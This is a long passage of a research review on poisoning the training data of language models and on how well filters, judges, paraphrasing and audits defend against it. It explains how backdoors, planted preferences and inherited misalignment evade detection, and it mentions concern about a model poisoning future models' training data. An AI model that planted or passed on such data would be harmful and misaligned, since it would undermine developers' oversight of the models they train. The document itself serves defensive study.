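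Filtering failed most clearly against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, whose success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0% even though the filter had caught 91% of the planted examples. In a follow-up run, removing every planted example lowered the rate to 1.6%, but removing only those the filter had found left it at 79%, so the missed 9% were enough to sustain the attack. The only other setting with a success rate above 10% was TokenSwap, at 39.2%. A follow-up run of TokenSwap ended at 6.3%, so chance may have contributed to the higher figure.

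Small amounts of planted data are a more serious problem. In tests of one attack at four planted shares below 5%, the filter removed a tenth of the data each time but caught none of the planted examples. It also removed 20% of a mixed collection with nothing planted in it, including 41% of the examples from one source. Several features can flag the same clean example simply because it comes from an unusual source.

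Using two alternative wordings of the planted text also reduced detection of one attack from 100% to 13%, although the filter still caught every planted example in two other attacks. The results are impressive for image-and-text data where a substantial share of the examples is planted, but they are little evidence that the method would find a few hundred planted documents in a web corpus.

### Filtering only one stage of training

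A developer can also filter at several stages of training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the effect of planting examples in two stages. Their backdoor made a chat model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained an ordinary English sentence used as the trigger.

The researchers first planted examples among 4,500 fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They then trained the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, swapping the two in some pairs. The table gives the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

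| Share of refusal examples planted | Share of answer pairs planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Before the training on answer pairs, planting 2% of the refusal examples made the backdoor work over 90% of the time. Training on clean answer pairs then seemed to remove it. But planting 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and 1% of the pairs was more effective than planting 1.5% of the pairs alone.

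Planted pairs alone had a success rate of 92.8% in this kind of training, so Sanderson and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that each attack looks negligible by itself. Their conclusion fits better when the developer uses the pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In that case, planting examples in the fine-tuning data alone or planting 5% of the pairs alone had almost no effect on the final model. Doing both worked in the larger models but not in the smallest.

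The researchers tested no data filters, so the lessons for filtering are inferences. Suppose 4% of the refusal examples are planted and a filter reduces that to 0.5%. If the answer pairs are clean, the finished model shows no backdoor with or without the filter, so the developer cannot tell from testing it whether the filter removed enough. If 1% of the pairs are planted, the 0.5% left in the refusal examples is enough for the backdoor to work every time. A developer who tunes each filter separately, with clean data in every other stage, could therefore set all of them too loosely.

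Thoroughly filtering the data for one stage can still help a lot. When the answer pairs were clean, even the largest planted share of refusal examples had no effect on the finished model. With a reward model, cleaning either dataset would probably have been enough. With direct training on pairs, cleaning only the fine-tuning data is not enough, because planted pairs work without planted fine-tuning examples. If a developer using direct training can carefully check only one of the two datasets, these results suggest checking the pairs.

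The combined effect also seems to depend on using the same trigger in both stages. When the researchers simulated two people planting different triggers, the trigger from the earlier stage had only a small effect after direct training on pairs and no measurable effect after training with a reward model. The main concern is therefore one person with access to both datasets, such as an employee or a contractor who supplies both. Using the same trigger in both datasets also gives the developer a second chance to find it, because a phrase too rare to stand out in either dataset might stand out in a search of both.

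### What developers disclose

The largest developers reveal very little about how they screen training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Its passage on training data refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not mention planted data or explain what the classifiers detect.

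OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has one sentence on the subject, which mentions a data processing pipeline intended partly to reduce personal information. The company's earlier preview card for GPT-5.6 gave slightly more detail, describing "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce potential risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering for public datasets. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same three methods, with safety filtering covering material such as pornography and violence. All of these could remove some planted text by accident, but the comment experiment shows that ordinary quality filters and deduplication may do little to distinguish planted text from the rest.

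Despite the silence, Anthropic at least is paying attention to the problem. One of its sabotage risk reports and its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview both list a section on a model poisoning the training data of future models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

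Companies may also be keeping their filtering rules secret on purpose, as the Forethought note advises, because a published rule is easier to evade. But outsiders could estimate how many planted comments reach Olmo 3's corpus only because the Allen Institute had released its tools, and they cannot do the same for Claude or GPT-6. A company could keep its rules secret and still publish how many harmless test documents its filters caught and how much clean data they removed.

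## Planted data that show no sign of the intended shift

The argument for filtering has three premises:

1. The shift comes from the content of the planted examples.
2. A filter can recognise that content.
3. Removing the examples that the filter recognises removes the shift.

The argument fits the "BadMagick" backdoor, where every planted example contained an odd string that counting words was enough to find. Since 2025, researchers have tested its premises on data with no such mark. Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that checking training examples one at a time is fundamentally limited, because examples that are each harmless can together teach a model something dangerous. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening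 and still make a model misaligned.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The strongest evidence against the premise about content comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They deleted every answer that broke the number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. This training raised how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a model without the instruction caused no comparable shift.

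Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

Misalignment carried over in the same way. The teacher in this test was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed every list containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

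Removing the suspect examples also failed to stop the teacher from passing on its misalignment. The misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and a filter deleted every wrong answer and everything that GPT-4.1 rated as even slightly suspect, which came to 56% of the teacher's output. A student trained on the remainder still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

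Cloud and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the filters just missed some faint reference to owls. The lists used only 16 different characters, which leaves little room for such a reference. Neither people nor a language model could reliably find the trait in the filtered data. Putting the lists in a model's prompt, without training on them, produced no preference for owls. The strongest evidence is that the preference did not reliably pass between models with different initial parameters, though any capable model should be able to read a hidden meaning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, but they reportedly started from the same initial parameters.

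### Why the content may not matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. Its logic is easiest to follow in a simplified case. Teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d to those parameters. Take any prompt, however unrelated, and let J describe how the model's output on that prompt responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

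Δ = η JᵀJd

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher on every prompt where the trait altered the output. Suppose the teacher's change was (0.1, 0.2) and the output on some prompt depends only on the first parameter, so J is (1, 0). With η = 1, the student changes by (0.1, 0), so it copies the part of the teacher's change that affects this prompt, even though the prompt has nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the proof no longer applies.

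The theorem covers a single small step, so it does not predict how strong a trait will be after full training, and in practice the strength varies a lot. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Training on number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points on average. The rise was 9.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and there was no rise in the smallest model.

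The training method may also matter. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found subliminal learning only with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), by another group, reaches the same conclusion. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA. The effect does extend beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports passing on a backdoor and a tendency to hack in this way, though the effect was sensitive to the exact setup.

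### Phantom Transfer

An obvious defence against subliminal learning is to avoid training a model on text written by a closely related model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found planted data that defeat this precaution. As described earlier, the data are short, ordinary answers from a model with an induced preference for a target, filtered to remove everything that visibly favours that target.

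The four targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The four main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. After training on answers that Gemma had written, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 80% of the time. On average, students named the target in 51% of answers after training on Gemma's data and in 37% after training on GPT-4.1's. (Draganov and colleagues give 51% as the average for all 32 runs, but their individual results average 44%.)

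They then tried eleven defences, including a random-removal control, on the data Gemma had written. The main comparison included ordinary and informed versions of the word-frequency filter and the language-model judge. None of these four filters caught more than 6% of the planted examples for any target.

The ordinary judge, which screened for the usual signs of trouble, flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the planted data, a smaller share than it had removed from clean data. In the Catholicism data, it flagged a request for a random password and a headline about an actor's death, for reasons unrelated to religion.

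The table shows how often the students named the target after training on the treated data. The first column of figures gives the average across all 16 combinations of target and student.

| Treatment of the data | All 16 runs | Catholicism, GPT-4.1 | Reagan, GPT-4.1 mini | UK, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 80% | 76% | 46% |
| Random removal | 56% | 64% | 78% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 52% | 74% | 84% | 36% |
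| Word frequency, informed | 53% | 80% | 84% | 34% |
| Judge | 53% | 74% | 62% | 34% |
| Judge, informed | 48% | 66% | 68% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% | 44% | 24% | 52% |

Single results are very noisy because each comes from one training run and fifty questions. For example, OLMo 2 went from 2% to 35% after a random tenth of the Stalin data was deleted, and the deletion is very unlikely to have caused that rise. The averages are less noisy, and they show that the two word-frequency filters and the ordinary judge did not help. The informed judge's average is eight points below random removal but only three below no treatment, so it is doubtful that it helped.

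### Is "marginal" the right word?

Draganov and colleagues write that even their strongest defences, the informed judge and paraphrasing, "only produce marginal reductions". This is accurate for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing.

The researchers paraphrased the data by having GPT-5.1-mini reword every answer, so they didn't need to identify any planted examples. Compared with random removal, paraphrasing lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 runs. If it had no effect and the runs were independent, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 4,000 tries. The average success rate fell from 56% to 36%, so paraphrasing removed more than a third of the shift. For Reagan on GPT-4.1 mini, the rate fell from 78% to 24%.

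Paraphrasing helped more for some targets than for others. Averaged over the four students, it cut the rate for Reagan from 82% to 50% and for Stalin from 36% to 16%, but for the United Kingdom only from 42% to 37%. The looser count, which includes related answers, sometimes fell less. For Catholicism on GPT-4.1, it fell from 88% to 74%, so part of the apparent improvement came from the model switching from one Christian answer to another.

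Still, no developer would accept a model that names the planted target in 36% of its answers, when models trained on clean data almost never name it. "Substantial but insufficient" would describe the effect of paraphrasing better than "marginal".

The other five defences were tested only on GPT-4.1 mini. Four of them look for unusual embeddings: activation clustering, spectral signatures, isolation forests and SPECTRE, which refines spectral signatures with more robust statistics. After these filters, the average rate across the four targets was between 50% and 63%, compared with 60% after random removal.

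The fifth was a classifier. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model on thousands of labelled examples to tell clean answers from those planted for each of the four targets, then removed everything it did not label as clean.

| Target (GPT-4.1 mini) | Random removal | Trained classifier | Examples left by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 34% | 11,965 |
| Reagan | 78% | 56% | 7,549 |
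| Stalin | 59% | 0% | 9,346 |
| UK | 36% | 36% | 4,266 |

The Stalin result is the only complete success in the experiments. Stalin was also the target the classifier recognised best, with an F1 score of 0.60, while the other targets scored between 0.26 and 0.42. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the result, since the preference for the United Kingdom survived on fewer than half as many examples. But this was one training run, and the random-removal control cut only a tenth of the data. A control that removed as much data as the filter did would have been more convincing.

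The classifier's overall accuracy was 40%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five categories. The planted examples therefore contain some trace of their target, even though a judge with a full description of the method could not find it. To train such a classifier, a defender would need thousands of known planted examples for the same target, which is realistic only after the defender has discovered part of a campaign.

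### What carries the preference?

The proof about shared starting points cannot explain the result in *Phantom Transfer*, because the preference passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues' reasoning implies that transfer between unrelated models suggests a signal many models can pick up. Draganov and colleagues propose that models learn similar associations during pretraining, so many of them link the same small habits of wording and framing to the same target.

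The examples that the informed judge removed from the data on the United Kingdom fit this idea. When asked for two liquids, the teacher answered "Tea. Rain." Its list of things people forget for a party included "Bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "Trash bags". These were the obvious cases, and the other 94% of the data may contain fainter ones. Open-ended prompts produce stronger planted data, which also fits the idea because these prompts give the teacher more choice of words.

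One of Draganov and colleagues' own experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared associations carry the preference. They made a teacher favour the target by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. Its unfiltered answers openly praised God's creation or firm leadership, which should carry the preference at least as well. Yet students named the target, or something close to it, less than 20% of the time in most settings and never more than 26%. The team calls the result confusing.

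Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for subliminal learning between copies of one model. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that certain number tokens are entangled with certain animals, so that making one more probable also makes the other more probable. Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning persists without the entangled tokens. They traced it to a small set of positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens.

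Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how the student picks up the trait. An instruction to love cats changes the teacher's activations much as a steering vector would, and training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers undid the student's change along that direction, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. The trait failed to transfer for four animals whose vectors could not shift the model's preferences. This account also explains why number lists rarely transfer traits across model families, since the same vector has different side effects in different models.

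*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives further evidence that quirks of the weights are involved. Adding random noise to the weights of the teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

Both kinds of signal may be present in *Phantom Transfer*. GPT-4.1's data shifted GPT-4.1 itself the most, to an average of 70%, compared with 14% for Gemma. This suggests that data shift a student more when it shares the teacher's weights. But Gemma's data shifted both GPT-4.1 models at least as much as they shifted Gemma, which suggests that sharing weights doesn't increase the shift.

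A defender needs to know whether the shift comes from shared associations in the data or from a signal that exists only in relation to one model's weights. A better reader, or a classifier with enough examples, could in principle find shared associations, but no reader could find the model-specific signal, because the content itself is innocuous.

The effect of paraphrasing also depends on where the signal lies. Rewording by an unrelated model should destroy most of the signal if it lies in the teacher's exact choice of tokens, but a faithful paraphrase will keep a signal that lies in what the teacher chose to mention, just as rewritten web pages kept most of the claims about brands. Many of the answers were also too short to change much. For example, the answer to "Explain what a fiscal deficit is" was "Spending exceeds revenue", which became "Expenditures exceed revenues".

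The paraphrasing model also has to be trustworthy. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model passed on its preference while faithfully paraphrasing unrelated text. Two of five traits carried over strongly, two weakly and one not measurably, and the researchers could not fully rule out slight differences in meaning. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that traits often survived paraphrasing, but they reworded only the prompts and left the teacher's answers unchanged, so their result is little evidence about Draganov and colleagues' method.

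### How far the results extend

The main datasets in *Phantom Transfer* consisted entirely of planted examples. The preference seemed to depend on the planted share, so a developer who mixes one suspicious dataset with a large amount of trusted data is in a much better position than these experiments suggest. However, the paper also tested a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of the data used to train it in was clean, and the backdoor still survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

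All the answers were also very short, because the training was supposed to teach brevity, so a judge has little text to assess. Longer answers might make the preference easier to detect or might contain more of it, but nobody has tested either possibility.

Asking a model for its favourite religion fifty times also shows only whether the target has reached the top of its list. This can miss smaller shifts, and it doesn't test whether the model would slant a history essay or a travel recommendation. When the researchers planted preferences for 30 public figures and asked broad questions such as who the model admired most, the largest Gemma model shifted by ten points or more for only 11 of them. The rate at which it named Neil Armstrong rose by 54 points, while the rate for George Orwell didn't rise at all. The model may have come to favour Orwell more, but not enough to name him over Marie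 Curie or Nelson Mandela. The method did work for something other than preferences, raising the share of answers in which a Llama model claimed to be conscious from 16% to 56%.

The team also did not formally test human reviewers. The samples looked harmless to them, but they do not know whether a careful reader would notice a pattern that the judges missed. Someone comparing several hundred answers might well find the mentions of tea and bin liners suspicious. The team trained all the open-weight students with LoRA, so the doubts about full training apply here too.

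These limits make the results less alarming for large, mixed datasets. But the filters still failed to recognise the planted examples, and that failure does not depend on how much clean data surrounds them.

### Checking the trained model as well

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should also track where data come from and audit the finished model. Their audits only partly support this. When they asked models about their favourite things and loyalties, a GPT-5 judge found something wrong in every evaluation of models with the Reagan preference, but it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean Gemma model, which was the only control.

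It is easier to detect that something is wrong with a model than to identify the problem. The judge identified it as a steered preference in 60% of cases for Gemma, 30% for GPT-4.1 mini, 10% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for OLMo 2. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another, gave the poisoned models scores close to the control's. Direct questions never led the judge to recognise that the backdoored models had a backdoor.

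Other defences change the training itself. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalise the student for departing from its original predictions, and weaken the penalty as training proceeds. When students trained on mathematical reasoning from a biased teacher, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of the teacher's preferred animal from 3.3 points to 0.9. The students' mathematics scores improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. The developer doesn't have to know which trait the teacher has, but the experiments covered only animal preferences and a tendency to answer in French.

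Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to discover an unknown trait from the changes in a model's weights. They have one suspect teacher write several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change every copy by about the same amount, while skills should vary with the task. With Δ̄ for the average change and S for the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

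S⁻¹Δ̄

Suppose the average change is 1 unit along the trait and 5 units along a mathematical skill, with variances of 0.1 and 10. Dividing each average by its variance gives 10 for the trait and 0.5 for the skill, so the resulting direction mostly represents the trait. The developer can amplify that direction until the trait appears in the model's output unprompted, then subtract the direction.

In tests with animal preferences, this method revealed the animal and suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. The calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, which a developer lacks if they have received only one batch from a contractor and cannot query the model that wrote it.

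## What filtering costs the trained model

A filter's effect on the model depends on which clean examples it removes as well as on how many. Filtering has four kinds of cost:

- The developer loses clean data that someone had to collect or write.
- The model may get worse at ordinary tasks.
- The loss may fall mainly on one subject or one group of people, which an average score can hide.
- The filter takes computing time.

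The amount of data a filter removes can differ greatly from the harm to the model. A model may do as well as before after losing a tenth of its training data, but it may do worse after losing a few hundred examples if they were its only examples of some skill. Lost data also matters more when there is little to spare. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues warn in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that heavily filtered and deduplicated datasets will become too small as developers spend more computing power on training.

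### Plotting attack success against utility

Most filters have a threshold, and a stricter setting removes more planted examples but also more clean ones. To choose a setting, a developer can train a model at each of several thresholds and plot retained utility, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, on the horizontal axis and attack success rate on the vertical axis. The unfiltered model is usually at the top right. As the filter gets stricter, the points move down because fewer attacks succeed, and left because the model loses utility. With a good filter, the curve falls steeply before it moves far to the left.

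The plot also needs a curve for random removal. At each threshold, the developer removes as many examples at random as the filter did, trains another model and plots the result. The gap between the curves shows the effect of choosing which examples to remove. If the curves coincide, random removal protects as well as the filter does. The fixed 10% control in *Insider Training* is a poor comparison for a filter that removes half of the data, because the amounts don't match.

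Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, report enough figures for a few points on such a plot. They planted 100 mislabelled examples that taught a 3-billion-parameter model to classify negative texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond. They then tried a filter and two changes to the training as defences.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Loss of accuracy |
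|---|---|---|
| None (ten epochs) | 92.8% | – |
| Filter that removes 6.3% of the data | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stopping after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Cutting the learning rate is the worst of the three defences, since stopping training early gives a lower attack success rate and loses less accuracy. The choice between filtering and stopping early depends on how much accuracy the developer will give up. Wan and colleagues point out that the developer has to make this choice without knowing whether the data contains planted examples.

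The paper reports no control in which the same share of data was removed at random. Such a control would have shown how much of the 3.0% loss came from having less data. The attack would probably still have worked, because removing 6.3% of the data at random would leave about 94 of the 100 planted examples.

The plot requires training 60 models, because each of the ten thresholds needs a filtered model and a control, each trained three times to average out chance. At the cost of the larger Olmo 3 model, that would be $165 million, so developers would have to use much smaller models and hope that the curves have the same shape in larger ones. The shape may change with model size, because the attack by Wan and colleagues succeeded more than twice as often on a model with 3 billion parameters as on one with 770 million.

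### Removing the examples with the highest loss

The filter in the table ranks examples by their training loss. A mislabelled example contradicts the rest of the data, so its loss should take longer to fall. Wan and colleagues trained a model for two epochs, measured its loss on every example and removed the 6.3% with the highest loss. This caught half of the planted examples. Their training set had about 5,000 examples, so the filter removed roughly 50 planted examples and 265 clean ones.

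How much data the filter must remove depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. Without fine-tuning, the filter had to remove 22.4% of the data to catch half of the planted examples. After six epochs, it had to remove 53.2%, slightly more than random removal would need, because the model had by then learned the planted examples too. Fine-tuning for two epochs worked best, and would add about a fifth to the computation needed for a ten-epoch training run.

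Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested the same filter in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, where the planted examples instead teach a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of the Democratic Party. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them planted. Filtering out the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the planted examples.

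A developer who used this filter would discard 4,952 clean examples to remove 48 planted ones. The planted share of the remaining data would rise slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. Removing half the data at random would have caught about 50 planted examples, so the filter did no better than random removal.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the planted refusals were easy to learn because the model could already refuse requests. This is plausible, but the timing of their measurement is a simpler explanation. They measured the loss after six epochs, when Wan and colleagues had found the filter no better than chance on their own planted data. Measuring after two epochs might have worked better. A developer would need known planted examples to find the right time to measure.

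### Unfamiliar data and safety training

Filters that compare training data with a trusted reference also remove clean examples that differ from the reference. They are especially likely to remove safety training data, because these contain the kinds of requests that ordinary instruction data leave out.

In a calibration test for *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues found that a word-frequency filter set to remove 10% of ordinary instructions removed 77.6% of a clean collection of harmful prompts, while the semantic filter removed 13.6%. This is probably because the word-frequency filter deletes every example that contains even one suspicious word. Once the threshold drops below the score of a word that is common in harmful requests, the filter removes a large part of the collection at once. The semantic filter scores each example as a whole, so the number of examples it removes grows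 more gradually as it is made stricter.

The developer could easily overlook such a loss. Suppose 300 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples teach refusal, the same share of safety data that Al Mamun and colleagues used. A word-frequency filter with these error rates would remove 970 of the 9,700 ordinary examples and 233 of the 300 refusals. That is 12% of the data, close to the 10% the developer expected, but only 67 refusals would remain, so a filter meant to prevent sabotage would have undone much of the safety training. Measuring the false positive rate separately for each kind of data would reveal the problem before training.

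Tests of general knowledge probably would not reveal any harm that filtering does to a model. Draganov and colleagues found that filtering left their models' MMLU-Pro scores unchanged on average, but they were comparing against poisoned models, whose scores had already fallen by 10 to 15 percentage points during training.

Single scores also varied too much to show a loss of three or four points. At the end of the reinforcement-learning runs with handwritten prompts about the United Kingdom, the model scored 38% after random removal, 40% after the language-model judge, 48% after the semantic filter and 57% after the word-frequency filter. None of these treatments removed more than about a tenth of the prompts, so most of the differences are probably noise.

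### What a model loses with a whole topic

*Deep Ignorance* provides better evidence on lost skill. O'Brien and colleagues used their blocklist and classifier to filter out text related to biological weapons, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They removed 8% of the pretraining documents, probably including a lot of harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 53 subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, leaving out the four closest to biological weapons. Other tests covered everyday physical reasoning, common sense and the ability to follow a long passage. They found no apparent net loss outside biology. In a blog post about the work, they add that the strictest version of the filter lowered MMLU scores slightly, while filtering sometimes improved other scores. They had expected more damage, and now think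 filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so their experiment did not measure the harm from having less data. They made up the difference by repeating a little of the remaining data. In one version, they also replaced the removed midtraining documents with other scientific documents that the classifier had cleared. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens can do the same, but one with 10,000 answers from a contractor may have nothing to replace the removed answers with.

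These results apply fairly well to the cost of filtering planted documents out of pretraining data. If removing 8% of a model's training documents, all on one broad subject, does no measurable harm elsewhere, then removing 1% scattered across all subjects probably does no measurable harm either. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the filter would stop the behaviour shift that the planted documents were meant to cause.

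Two projects from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, filtered toxic or harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss both projects, suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular facts. A planted preference for a brand and a habit of switching to German after a trigger are both tendencies. The distinction is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to treat filtering's success against biological knowledge as evidence about planted data.

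### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents also deletes any useful text around the unwanted part. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology.

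A small classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, the marked tokens stay in the text as context, but the developer does not train the model to predict them. The other version also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original.

Rathi and Radford plotted a trade-off like the one described above, but with lost medical knowledge in place of a lower attack success rate. They varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. When removing tokens and removing documents did equal damage to the model's predictions of medical text, removing tokens consistently did less damage to its predictions of biology text.

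In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Removing tokens slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on scores in subjects further from medicine.

A further cost appeared only when Rathi and Radford later trained the models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, a problem that had not shown up in its exam scores in other subjects.

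Removing tokens could help against planted comments on web pages, because the developer could cut the comment and keep the article. Nobody has tested this. One obstacle is that Rathi and Radford's classifier needed a known topic, and a developer looking for an unknown preference does not have one. Another is that a partial cut may leave enough of a trigger for a backdoor to work, as Qi and colleagues found with inserted sentences.

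### Uneven loss across groups

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured whose names disappear when developers filter web text for harmful or low-quality content. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl and matched the people named in them to a database built from Wikidata, finding about 128,000 mentions per sample on average. They grouped the people by gender and as either Western or post-colonial, the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities. The table shows the share of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

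| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mainly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list, hate speech | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
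| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to web pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The people's occupations suggest that this is because a filter against sexual words removes text about some women much more often than text about most men. Among Western women, the harm filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, though that occupation was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text.

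Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word-list filters make women more underrepresented, but the change is small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the word list with the largest effect. The quality filters have a bigger effect in the opposite direction. The one that compares pages with those shared on Reddit raises women's share to 24.7%.

The study covers only people prominent enough to be in Wikidata, where men and Westerners are overrepresented. The researchers also trained no models, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown. Their method is still useful because filters against planted data, such as keyword lists, can also remove far more from one subject than from others. A developer could detect this without training a model by counting removals by subject, as the study did by group.

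### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

A developer can also keep a flagged prompt and replace its answer. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared this with deletion on a dataset of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary conversations. Training on this dataset makes a model broadly misaligned. Epifano randomly chose 1,712 of the bad examples, a quarter of them, and either deleted them or had a language model replace each answer with a correct one. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of training steps.

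Epifano trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on each version of the dataset and asked it 56 open questions, 20 times each. With the original dataset, 28.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The table shows the rates after Epifano treated a tenth, a quarter or half of the bad examples.

| Share of bad examples treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
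| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the larger differences are unlikely to be. Correcting a quarter of the examples also worked better than deleting them, by 5.1 percentage points on a Gemma model and by 14.9 points on a dataset of risky financial advice.

Correcting bad examples reduced misaligned answers more than deleting them did, partly because it lowers the bad examples' share of the dataset further. Correcting a quarter of them lowers their share from 50% to 37.5%, while deleting a quarter lowers it to 43%. But deleting half lowers the share to 33%, and the model still gave misaligned answers more often than when a quarter were corrected, so the correct answers must also have helped in their own right.

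Two other comparisons support this. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers without correcting them left the rate at 29.6%, so new wording alone brought no clear benefit. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad examples with an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction.

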